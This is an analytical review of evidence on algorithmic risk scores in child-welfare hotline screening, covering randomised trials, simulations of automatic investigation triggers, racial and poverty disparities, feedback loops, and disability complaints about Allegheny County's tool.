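Harm apparently fell because teams chose different children at every level of the score. Among children whom staff screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score. Nobody investigated these children after that referral, so the difference suggests that teams got better at recognising who was safe to leave alone, though it could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). Investigators, who did not see the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children sent to them, up from 6%.

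With the score on screen, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all of the benefit came from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more time to consider what had recently changed. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the differences in wording are small, about four percentage points each.

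The true effect may well be smaller than the estimated average fall in harm of 0.05 standard deviations. Staff investigated only 30% of the children, so by a rough calculation, even if the score had changed every choice of whom to investigate, each change would have had to reduce harm by about 0.17 standard deviations (0.05 ÷ 0.30) to produce that average. If the score changed one investigation in three, each change would have had to reduce harm by 0.5, slightly more than the 0.46 gap between children who entered care during the trial and those who did not. That is a lot to expect from sending an investigator to one family instead of another.

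### In Northampton County, staff did act on high scores

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a different result from a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw a risk score alongside the usual records for a random selection of cases. Access to the score led to more placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later referrals for maltreatment.

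In Colorado, staff with a score did not investigate more high-scoring children. The researchers detected no change in placements or re-referrals, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in placements. In Northampton, staff did more for the children with the highest scores. This may be because the two groups of staff were making different decisions. A Colorado team had to decide whether an allegation called for any inquiry, and a family's long history could not make up for a weak allegation. A supervisor choosing which cases to examine more closely can reasonably give history more weight.

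It is harder to tell whether the Northampton children were safer. The county's tool predicts placement, so if supervisors respond to a high score in ways that lead to placement, the score helps cause the outcome it predicts. Later referrals could fall because there is less maltreatment, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the household that people had been reporting, or because a teacher who knows that the agency is involved sees no need to call again. Hospital records like those used in Colorado would help separate these explanations.

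In Baron and colleagues' study, supervisors chose which high-scoring cases to pursue. So even on the favourable reading, the study did not test a rule of pursuing every high-scoring case, and nobody knows what would have happened if supervisors had pursued the rest.

*New AI tool helps Northampton Co*, from LehighValleyNews.com, describes an earlier trial in which the county let the score replace a supervisor's review for low-risk families. Front-line screeners did not see the score. When a screener wanted to drop a report, a supervisor ran the tool. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor didn't have to read the file and the county took no further action. A rule like this saves time and spares families an investigation, but a score based on old records is unlikely to catch something the screener missed in the caller's account.

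Evidence is mixed from other places where staff use scores after an investigation has opened. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied more than a million investigations without randomisation. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, he found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Safe and Stable Futures, which campaigns for these tools, says Los Angeles County's pilot reduced repeat reports without increasing placements. Its leaflet gives no study design, so the claim is weak evidence compared with a randomised trial.

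### What caseworkers said about the scores in Douglas County

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a similar tool after a feasibility study of old referrals. Staff had been screening out many of the children with the highest scores and screening in many of those with the lowest (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020). Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman then ran a randomised trial in which only some teams could see the score.

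Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, summarise the trial as showing that staff with the score became slightly more likely to screen in high-risk children, with no matching change for low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial included too few children to detect effects on their later welfare, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The design also made effects harder to detect, because the county randomised the teams meeting on a given day instead of the families. A family reported twice could have a score the first time and none the second, so the two groups of families became less distinct over time.

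The county also filmed some of the meetings during the trial. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed discussions of 207 referrals, some with a score available to the team, and found only two in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team was about to screen out an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker asked the others to reconsider unexplained cuts on the child. In the other, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker contacted the colleagues handling that referral to make sure somebody spoke to the family.

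Otherwise teams kept to what they had decided. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score conflicted with their decision, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong, such as old allegations that the agency had already investigated, but they never questioned a score that supported it. Some of their reasons were good, but people who examine only the scores they dislike will tend to find fault with the tool whether or not it is right.

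Several staff members also wrongly assumed that the tool used parents' criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues recorded these meetings soon after the launch, when staff had received three hours of training and knew that researchers were watching, so later practice may differ.

The score may have mattered less in Douglas County than in the larger Colorado county because teams saw it later. Douglas County teams opened the tool after they had discussed the referral and reached a view. In Grimon and Mills' trial in the larger county, teams opened it after hearing the allegation but before discussing it. Opening the tool late keeps the score from biasing the discussion, but also limits how much the score can improve it. The counties also differed in other ways, and no trial has directly compared showing the score before and after the discussion.

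### A county where only morning teams could see the score

The western county described earlier launched its tool in December 2021, but because of a limit in its computer system, teams could see scores only at morning meetings. Haim and Vaithianathan use this as a natural experiment, with about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, estimates the tool's effect as

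(morning rate after − morning rate before) − (afternoon rate after − afternoon rate before)

Haim and Vaithianathan use the change among afternoon teams to estimate what would have happened in the morning without the tool. This requires knowing which referrals went to morning meetings before the launch, but they lack precise records of that. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, but the types of referral also differed, and some or all of this gap may have existed before the launch. The researchers adjust for the supervisor and the date, which only partly solves the problem.

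The paper is also inconsistent about what changed. According to its summary, access to the score reduced screening in for low-risk referrals and moved some families from formal investigation to the milder assessment track. In the results, one sentence attributes the overall effect mainly to higher screening-in rates for low-risk referrals, and the next reports a negative effect for those referrals. The first sentence probably describes raw averages and the second adjusted estimates. The results also include a slight overall rise in formal investigations and fewer assessments, which doesn't fit the summary. Almost the only safe conclusions from the study are that the score had little effect on decisions about high-risk families, and that the effects elsewhere were small and faded with time.

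Haim and Vaithianathan also compare referrals where the team looked at the score with those where it did not. Teams that looked screened in 46% of referrals, against 39% for the others, and 56% of the children were later reported again, against 51%. These differences do not measure the tool's effect, because team leaders chose when to look and could do so only in the morning, when teams screened in more referrals anyway. In a separate estimate, Haim and Vaithianathan instead find that use of the tool is associated with a re-referral rate about three percentage points lower.

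### The first simulation: let the score decide

Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the score alone determined which children were investigated, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score and evidence other than a score for others. They instead simulated such a group using data on the children whose teams had no score.

They ranked these children by score and supposed that the county would screen in the top 30%, the same share as staff did. This sorts the children into four groups:

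| | The score would screen in | The score would screen out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Staff screened in** | Use the harm that occurred | Assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| **Staff screened out** | Subtract an assumed benefit, R | Use the harm that occurred |

Where staff and the score agree, the researchers already know the outcome. For children whom staff investigated and the score would not, they assume that leaving the child alone would have done no harm, which favours the score. For children whom only the score would investigate, they calculate

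simulated harm = max(y − R, H)

Here y is the harm the child actually suffered, R is the assumed reduction in harm from an investigation, and H is the lowest possible harm, meaning no hospital visits of the relevant kinds. Nobody knows R, so the researchers repeat the calculation for a range of values.

For values of R below one standard deviation, which Grimon and Mills consider realistic, children whose teams had the score did better than children in the simulation, but the difference could be due to chance. For larger values, the two groups did about equally well. Grimon and Mills conclude that staff with the score "likely outperformed" the score alone. This is plausible, because staff who match a rule tested under favourable assumptions may well do better than the rule would without them.

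However, the simulation favors the score less than it appears to, because it assumes that every investigation reduces harm by the same amount, R. Among the worst-off 1% of children, harm ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the average, and the trial's clearest result was that fewer children ended up in this group. If the score would have picked out a child whose harm was 10, a simulated investigation with an R of 1 reduces that to 9, which leaves the child among the worst off. The comparison therefore counts all the extreme harm that staff with the score prevented, but almost none of the extreme harm that the score alone might prevent.

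The assumption about children whom only staff investigated is also not always generous. If some investigations cause harm or extra hospital visits, the children involved would have had better recorded outcomes without one.

Grimon and Mills also tested a rule with perfect foresight, which screens in the 30% of children who later suffered the most harm. Even this rule does better than staff with the score only if R is above 0.5. Since a rule with perfect foresight can fail this test, we can learn little from the test about a rule with an AUC of 0.76.

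Staff decisions were almost unrelated to the score, so staff would have screened out about 70% of the children in the top 30% of scores. Letting the score decide would therefore bring in about 21% of all children for a new investigation. To match the trial's average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations, these investigations would have to reduce harm by 0.05 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.24 standard deviations each, assuming the children left out were no worse off. That may be achievable, since the trial's result implies gains of at least 0.17 for every investigation that staff reallocated. Staff with the score do better than the score alone only if the high-scoring children they passed over would have gained less than the children they chose.

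### The second simulation: investigate every child above a threshold

A county could instead let staff decide as before, but require an investigation of every child who scores above a high cutoff. Grimon and Mills look at children with a score of 20 whom staff had screened out, since these are the first children such a rule would add to those investigated.

When teams did not have the score, the children scoring 20 whom they did not investigate went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. A mandatory rule would have sent investigators to children in real trouble. When teams had the score, the figure was only about 0.1. They did not investigate more of the children scoring 20, but they apparently chose better which ones to leave out. When teams have the score, a mandatory rule would therefore add investigations of children who were, on average, not much worse off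 than other reported children.

This argument is more convincing than the first simulation and needs fewer assumptions, but it applies only to staff who already see the score. For a county whose staff have no score, the same figures support a threshold.

The samples are small, though. If scores were spread evenly, only about 80 screened-out children in each group had a score of 20. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.07. An average of 0.1 could also include a few children in grave danger, whom a mandatory rule would reach. And the figures measure only the harm the children suffered, so we can't tell from them how much an investigator would have prevented.

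The simulation also assumes that staff would keep making the same decisions once the rule existed, but they might not. A team that knows the county will investigate every referral scored 20 has less reason to discuss those referrals carefully. And if the county can't hire more investigators, each mandatory investigation displaces one that the team would have chosen.

### Why a high risk may not mean a high benefit

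A risk score ranks children by how likely something bad is to happen. An agency with a limited number of investigators gets the most from sending them where they will make the most difference, which can produce another order. In the notation used earlier, Y(0) is the outcome if staff screen a child out. If Y(1) is the outcome for the same child if staff screen the child in, then

risk = E[Y(0) | X]

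benefit = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

In a hypothetical case, an agency can investigate only one of two children. The first has a 40% chance of serious harm, but a caseworker already visits every week, and a new investigation would reduce the chance only to 38%. The second has a 15% chance because the mother's new boyfriend is violent. Nobody at the agency knows about him, and an investigation would reduce the chance to 5%. The agency should choose the second child, despite the lower risk, because an investigation would reduce that child's risk by ten percentage points rather than two.

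The same point applies to the cut-off C ÷ (B + C) from the discussion of false alarms. If B, the benefit of a warranted investigation, varies from child to child, no single cut-off is right for all children.

Many high-scoring children in the Colorado trial resemble the first child. About 30% of those with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year, and many had an open case. Staff in Douglas County voiced this reasoning. Eiermann and colleagues describe four times when staff screened out a referral because a social worker or substance-abuse counsellor was already involved. Another time, a team screened out a referral for a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

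Grimon and Mills think their teams also chose which children to investigate partly by how much an investigation would help, which would explain how harm fell without more investigations of high-scoring children. They infer this from the pattern of results. They could not measure the benefit for any child, because the same child can't be observed both with and without an investigation.

There is also an objection of principle. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) describes standard practice in child welfare as finding the riskiest cases, because the system must respond whenever it significantly suspects that a child is in danger. On this view, an agency must not pass over a child in grave danger just because its last three investigations achieved nothing. That is a strong reason to do something for the child, but a weaker reason to open a fourth investigation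 like the first three, which is all that an automatic trigger would do.

### The case for following the score

The results so far may make human judgement look better than it is. Haim and Vaithianathan cite decades of research, some of it in child protection, in which even simple statistical rules predicted more accurately than experts working without them.

Their own data also support this. In the western county, staff decisions to screen in a referral did not predict which children the agency would remove within two years, while the score predicted this well. Staff can fairly reply that they were not trying to predict removal, whereas the developers built the model to do so. But screening a child in is the usual first step towards removal, so staff decisions had an advantage as predictors and still predicted it poorly.

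The Colorado trial contains better evidence against unaided staff, because that evidence does not depend on removal. The score predicted hospital visits, which its developers had never used, and staff without the score were no more likely to investigate a child who scored 20 than a child with a low score. They did not investigate a group of high-scoring children who later suffered well above-average harm. If the only choice were between staff with no score and a mandatory threshold, there would be a good case for the threshold.

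It is harder for the score alone to outperform staff who have it, but their advantage may depend on conditions that many hotlines lack. In Colorado, about five people discussed each referral and had to agree, while elsewhere one screener and a supervisor may make the decision. Experience also matters. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that newer workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. If most staff eventually come to follow the score, a human decision will cost more than an automatic one and add little. The senior workers were also far more likely than newer ones to screen in referrals with the same score and similar facts, but how closely each group followed the score does not show which was right.

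Staff in these trials also had an advantage by design, because the models did not use the current allegation and so left out something important that staff always knew. Grimon and Mills suspect that this helped staff to use the score well, because they knew what it lacked. Current language models can analyse the caller's account of the allegation, and Eiermann and colleagues list tools that do so among the subjects for future research. If a score took account of a fresh injury, staff would have less to add, and none of these trials shows whether staff with such a score would do better than the score alone.

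### The trial that nobody has run

A county could test an automatic rule, at least in cases where the law lets staff decide whether to investigate. It could randomly assign high-scoring families either to have their score shown to staff or to have an investigation start by default, and then compare hospital visits between the two groups. It could keep each household in the same group, as Grimon and Mills did.

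The main obstacle to this trial is the number of children it would need. Both groups would have the score, so the difference between them would probably be smaller than the difference between having a score and having none. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many children, or nearly 19,000 if scaled up from the Colorado trial. Allegheny's high-risk protocol covered about 5,100 cases in a year, so a county of that size would need almost four years. Several counties with similar tools could finish sooner by running the trial together.

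## Which families would be flagged?

A risk model works from whatever records an agency can obtain, and public agencies hold more records on poor families than on others. A parent who gets treatment for depression at a public clinic may have an entry in Allegheny County's data, while a parent who pays a private therapist probably does not. In 2023, Marissa Gerchick and colleagues audited the county's screening tool for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. Their audit, ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, counts how many of the households referred from 2010 to 2014 had anyone with a record in three public systems:

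| Anyone in the household had ever | Black households | Other households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Been in the juvenile probation system | 27% | 9% |
| Been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The tool does not use race as an input, but jail and probation records carry some of the same information. These records are also permanent, and a night in jail counts whether or not it led to a conviction.

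In her book *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks argues that such tools oversample the poor. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) contrasts her argument with agencies' hope of better decisions. But poor children may also be in more danger. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) cite recent evidence that poverty itself raises the risk of maltreatment. A poor family's higher score may therefore be partly a correct prediction and partly a result of being better documented, and the records alone are not enough to separate the two.

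The county answers such worries by saying that the tool is more accurate than what it replaced. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) agrees with the ethicists the county had consulted that not using the most accurate measure would raise serious ethical problems of its own. That reply is fair if the county measures accuracy against harm, but weaker if it measures accuracy against placement, which depends partly on whom the county has investigated.

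### How a trigger would feed on its own results

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals a year from each of two neighbourhoods, North and South. In each, 100 of the referred children are in enough danger that a court would remove them if anyone investigated. Staff have always investigated a larger share of referrals from North, and within each neighbourhood they choose which referrals to investigate no better than at random. The county then trains a model on which children were removed, and automatically investigates any referral with a predicted risk above 5%.

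| Invented example | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children in danger each year | 100 | 100 |
| Investigations before the trigger | 600 | 400 |
| Placements before the trigger | 60 | 40 |
| Risk the model predicts | 6% | 4% |
| Investigations with the trigger | 1,000 | 400 |
| Placements with the trigger | 100 | 40 |
| Risk the retrained model predicts | 10% | 4% |

The children were in equal danger throughout, but North now looks two and a half times as dangerous as South. The county might conclude that the first model underestimated the risk in North. Each year, 60 endangered children in South still go unnoticed. If the county could carry out only 1,000 investigations, all of them would be in North under the trigger. South would then have no placements, and the retrained model would predict no risk there.

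Earlier investigations also affect later scores directly. An investigator may visit a family in North and find nothing wrong, but the visit stays on file. If the model counts past investigations, the family's score will be higher the next time somebody calls, which makes another visit more likely.

The effect would be weaker in practice than in the example, because real screeners choose better than at random and a child they screen out may still come to the agency's notice later. In Allegheny, the part of the loop that runs through placements has barely had time to operate. According to the ACLU, the version of the tool in use in early 2021 still relied on referrals from 2010 to 2014, and most of their two-year outcomes came before the tool's launch. But the part that runs through a family's record can operate without retraining, because the tool looks up the latest records at each call.

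Human discretion slows the feedback loop by adding evidence that would be missing if staff always followed the score. Allegheny's staff, for instance, investigated some low-risk cases against the default, and some of those investigations led to services. A county with an automatic trigger could get similar evidence by investigating a small random sample of low-scoring referrals. Some of those visits would be needless, but the county would learn whom the model misses.

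### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

About half of Allegheny's referrals involve a Black child, in a county where 13.5% of people are Black. A screening tool cannot change this, because it runs only after someone has called. Part of the gap may come from the people who make the referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies which found that doctors may be more likely to report possible abuse if the child is Black, and to overlook it if the child is white. They also cite research that attributes much of the gap to real differences in risk, linked to poverty.

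Rittenhouse and colleagues ask what happened next. They compare 79,725 general protective services referrals, which the county may screen out, from January 2010 to September 2019. A referral counts as Black if it lists at least one Black child, and as white if it lists no Black child and at least one white child. Like the study of the western county, theirs uses difference-in-differences, here to compare how screen-in rates changed for Black and white referrals after the tool's launch in August 2016:

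| Referrals compared | Gap in screen-in rates before | Change after the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| With the same score and similar circumstances | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |

The last row is the most relevant to an automatic trigger, because the county set most of these referrals to be investigated by default. About two-thirds of the gap disappeared in this group. The row doesn't exactly match the referrals under that default, because the researchers rescored old referrals with a later version of the model, and staff may have seen a lower score at the time. The data also stop in September 2019, so for most of the period they cover after the launch, the county was using the early "mandatory" flag, which staff overrode fairly often.

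These figures measure the tool's effect only if the gap would have stayed the same without it. A county campaign against bias in the summer of 2016, for example, would have produced the same pattern. Rittenhouse and colleagues find no consistent trend before the launch, and they point out that a rival explanation would have to affect high-scoring referrals more than others, which makes most such explanations less likely. But in their year-by-year results, the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, while the improvement lasted among high-scoring referrals. The 3.3-point average therefore probably overstates the lasting change across all referrals.

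Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose. But their result agrees with the second Stanford evaluation, which found modestly narrower racial gaps under the later default.

### Why a smaller gap at the top can mean a larger gap overall

Investigating high-scoring families by default almost automatically narrows the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families in that group. If the county investigates all of them, the gap is zero, whatever led to their high scores. But a larger share of Black families than of white families may have high scores.

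The ACLU audit found that the high-risk protocol would have covered 33% of Black households and 20% of others. Suppose staff had been investigating 65% of the high-scoring Black households and 55% of the other high-scoring households. An automatic trigger would raise both rates to 100%, adding about 12 investigations for every 100 Black households referred (33 × 0.35) and 9 for every 100 others (20 × 0.45). It would close the ten-point gap in investigation rates among high-scoring households but widen the gap among all referred households by about two and a half points, unless staff cut back on other investigations.

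The overall racial gap did not grow in Allegheny, because the gap also shrank at lower scores. Staff decided those lower-scoring cases themselves, so the result depended on their decisions as well as on the default.

The gap in removals from home also narrowed by about half. Before the launch, referrals with a Black child were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked this result by using abuse referrals as a comparison group, since the county investigates those whatever the score. They estimated a similar narrowing of 1.7 points, though it is significant only at the 10% level.

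The researchers then ask whether the smaller gaps left children of either race worse off. They measure missed danger by counting referrals that staff screened out but that ended in placement within six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of white referrals and from 3.02% to 2.70% of Black referrals. Investigations that led to no placement within six months became slightly less common overall for both races, but more common among high-scoring families. The researchers conclude that decisions improved for both groups.

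That conclusion is plausible but depends on a weak measure of missed danger. A county that investigated everyone would have no missed cases by this definition, because it would screen nobody out. Some of the fall in missed cases among high-scoring families must therefore come from screening fewer of them out. Whether the extra visits were worthwhile depends on what they did for the families who kept their children, and the study has no data on that.

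### What the score alone would have done

A second group of researchers reached an apparently opposite result. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with those the tool would have made alone. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. They repeated the analysis with it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

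With the corrected data, a rule that followed the score alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children. Staff who had the score chose to investigate 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children, which cut the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1. This result barely changed from the first analysis. In that analysis, the score had also seemed more accurate than staff at predicting the outcome it was designed to predict, but with the corrected data it seemed slightly less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

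Their simulated rule is harsher than any the county has used. Under it, 58% of all children would have been investigated, more than staff investigated, which may explain some of the difference between 17.9 and 7.1. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2022 reanalysis by using the score to select the same number of referrals as staff did. They still find a wider gap with the score alone, 15 points compared with 9 for staff decisions.

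Rittenhouse and colleagues object that such exercises are purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a reasonable defence of Allegheny's tool, but the exercises are what matter for a county considering an automatic trigger, which would start investigations without a caseworker's decision.

### Why both findings can be true

The two groups of researchers compare staff who have a score with different alternatives. Liu and colleagues discuss the general problem under the name "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning what an organisation would do if it had no predictive model. Rittenhouse and colleagues use that comparison, while Stapleton and colleagues mainly ask what the model would do if it had no staff. Putting the results together shows how they fit:

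| Gap between Black and other referrals or children | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 points | About 7.6 points | Not tested |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 points | 7.1 points | 17.9 points |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |

(The first two rows compare Black with white, and the last compares Black with everyone else.)

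The three studies reach different conclusions about whether the tool narrowed the gap. In the last two rows, the gap hardly changed after the tool was introduced. Both of those studies use a baseline that starts in 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues use one that starts in 2010. The gap was unusually small in the spring of 2016, just before the launch, and that quarter has much more weight in a baseline of 19 months than in one of six and a half years. The studies also exclude different referrals. The evidence that advice narrowed the gap is therefore fairly good but not conclusive, while both studies that tested the score alone found that it would have widened the gap.

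The regression results in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study help to explain why. At the same score, the odds that staff would screen in a referral were about 1.5 times as high if it involved a Black child, both before and after the launch. An automatic rule would end that difference in treatment. But Black families also have higher scores on average, and the rule would give the score more weight than staff do, which would widen the racial gap in screen-in rates. In Allegheny, the second effect would have been larger than the first.

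Staff narrowed the gap by using other information and reading the records in context. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff overrode the score more often for Black families. A post by GroupLens (2022), a research lab whose members worked on the study, describes a worker who looked through criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker saw no connection between a prison term from ten years earlier and the current call.

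*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the county brought in a tool to improve decisions and now relies on screeners to reduce the tool's bias. That correction may not last, because newer workers follow the score more closely. As experienced workers leave, staff decisions may come to resemble the simulated ones. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found no racial difference in how experience affected decisions, so the newer staff were not harsher towards Black families in particular.

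### Higher thresholds and other places

Triggering investigations only at the very highest scores would affect fewer families, but it can make the selected group more racially unbalanced. In Stapleton and colleagues' figures, the broad rule selects Black children 1.36 times as often as white children (67.9% against 50.0%). Automatically investigating only children whose scores carried the "mandatory" flag would have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a ratio of 1.56. The gap in percentage points is smaller under the narrower rule (11.7 instead of 17.9), so a critic and a defender of the trigger could each cite an accurate figure.

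Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive this pattern mathematically. Take two groups whose risks follow bell curves of equal width, with one group's average higher than the other's by Δ. Let D be the share of the higher-risk group that a rule selects, divided by the share of the other group. When the cut-off t is high,

ln D ≈ t × ρ × Δ, plus a term that stays limited as t rises

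Here ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately the score ranks people by risk. The ratio grows when the agency selects fewer people or the score becomes more precise. With an imprecise score, many cases near the cut-off depend on chance, regardless of group.

Moon and colleagues used a language model's reading of case notes to score how far each of 583 Toronto families was from its service goals. They compared families in two parts of the city, not racial groups. The gap between the two areas tended to widen as they selected fewer families, and it shrank when they added random noise to the scores. Adding noise is not a good fix, because it sends investigators to the wrong families in both areas. But a county cannot assume that a more accurate model will trigger investigations more evenly across groups.

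Results from elsewhere are mixed. In the large Colorado county, Grimon and Mills found that showing staff the score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-scoring children. They think a low score may have led staff to stop relying on stereotypes. The finding may not carry over to a county like Allegheny, because only about 4% of the children involved with the Colorado agency are Black. It also concerns children whose scores are too low for any trigger to flag. In Kentucky's courts, the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges got a risk score for bail decisions, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. Eiermann and colleagues, who surveyed such research, describe the effects of risk scores as uneven across places and often modest.

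### Poverty and the choice of inputs

The pattern for poverty in Allegheny resembles the one for race. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared children from neighbourhoods where at least 20% of households were poor with all others:

| Share of referrals screened in | Poorer neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool | 66% | 61% |
| Staff with the tool | 58% | 57% |
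| Score alone | 65% | 54% |

The gap almost vanished after the launch, though the researchers' regression does not show that the tool caused this. If the score alone had decided, the gap would have been 11 points.

The size of such gaps depends partly on choices that developers may regard as technical. For example, the version of the tool that the county was using in 2021, which the ACLU audit examined, gave each household the score of its highest-scoring child. When the auditors looked at children individually, Black and other children were spread across most scores in similar proportions. The 33% and 20% figures appeared once each household had a single label. Scores rise partly because some families are larger, but Black households also scored higher than others of the same size.

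Before the tool existed, the county had a policy of assessing every child on a referral, which is a reason to score all of them. The auditors point out that this policy does not settle what screeners should see. The county could show them every child's score, for example, or only the score of the child the caller was worried about.

Another choice was to include juvenile probation records. Among children named as alleged victims, Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to be or have been on probation. When the auditors retrained the model without these records, its area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The share of affected families labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%, but a large majority kept the label. Removing a record has a limited effect because other facts about the same family carry similar information.

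So the county could leave out the most unequal records while barely reducing accuracy by its own measure. It would still need to check individual children's scores, since some could change a lot even if the average barely moved. The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

### Disability and the Justice Department

The audited version also used three facts about behavioural health, which covers mental health and drug treatment. The auditors compared records that were identical except that, in some, the alleged perpetrator had a history in the public behavioural health system. Records with that history scored zero to three points higher. A three-point increase can raise a score from 15, where staff decide whether to investigate, to 18, where the county investigates by default.

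A behavioural health record may mean that a parent is too ill to look after a child, or that a parent who was ill is getting help. A screener can ask the caller which is more likely, but an automatic trigger would treat both parents alike. It would also miss a parent who is just as ill but has no such record because they were treated privately or not at all. Retraining the model without these records lowered the area under the curve by less than 0.01.

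The US Justice Department's civil rights lawyers had been scrutinising the Allegheny tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). The version in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) describes a complaint that Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, filed with the department in October 2022 for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* adds that the department's lawyers had contacted Frank before she filed a complaint for one family, the Hackneys. She also filed or helped with claims for two other families, which involved mental health conditions and addiction.

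None of these accounts reports a finding against the county. The ABA Journal reports that the department was considering a formal investigation, but it is unclear whether one began or what became of the complaints. It would also be hard to show how the tool affected any single case. A high score can lead to an investigation, but the investigator does not see the score, and a court decides whether the child enters care.

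Reason's *Child Welfare Algorithm May Unfairly Target Disabled Parents, Complaints to DOJ Allege* reports the county's reply that the tool is meant to reduce human error. It may do so on average. The complaint is narrower: a record of disability or treatment should not count against a parent. A tool can reduce errors overall and still count such a record against parents.

### Oregon's withdrawal

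Oregon stopped using its screening algorithm in 2022, after critics warned that it could affect Black families disproportionately. According to Gizmodo (2023), an agency spokesperson said only that the algorithm would "no longer be necessary", while the deputy director wrote of a commitment to "quality improvement and equity". Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had raised concerns about racial bias with the agency, said that such decisions were too important to leave to "untested algorithms". Rittenhouse and colleagues report that California's social services department also dropped plans for a predictive tool, partly because of worries about race.

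Without published results, Oregon's decision to withdraw its tool is weak evidence that the tool was biased. Withdrawing a tool also doesn't remove bias from screening, because staff still choose whom to investigate. In Allegheny, staff working without a score had screened in referrals with a Black child at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those with a white child. Oregon would need to compare this gap at its own hotline with and without the tool to know whether the withdrawal made screening fairer.

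## Is a prediction a good enough reason to investigate a family?

A county could solve most of the problems described so far and still face a moral objection. Even if its model was accurate, worked equally well for Black and white families and ignored medical records, the county would still investigate some parents because children in families with similar records had come to harm. Some people think a child's safety is reason enough to do this, while others think the government needs a reason that concerns the parents themselves. The cut-off C ÷ (B + C) can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what belongs in B and C and about whether a high probability is ever enough by itself to justify an investigation.

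### The case for a trigger

Babies depend on an adult to notice a problem and call a hotline, and often nobody does. *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (Veale, 2019), a review of the plan that became Hello Baby, reports that in about 65% of child fatalities in the county, nobody had ever referred the child. Most of these children were babies and toddlers. If the figure includes deaths from illness or ordinary accidents, it overstates how many deaths an investigation triggered by a risk score could have prevented. Even so, a hotline tool can't help a child whom nobody reports.

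Even when someone calls, staff might not act. Child Welfare Monitor's *A potentially lifesaving algorithm in Allegheny County, PA* retells a case in which a teacher reported that a three-year-old had watched a man die of an overdose in her home. Earlier calls about the family went back to 2008 and included allegations of sexual abuse, domestic violence and too little food. The screener was about to screen the call out as low risk, but the tool gave it a score of 19 and an investigator went to the home. The mother could not care for the children because she was still using drugs, and they went to live with relatives.

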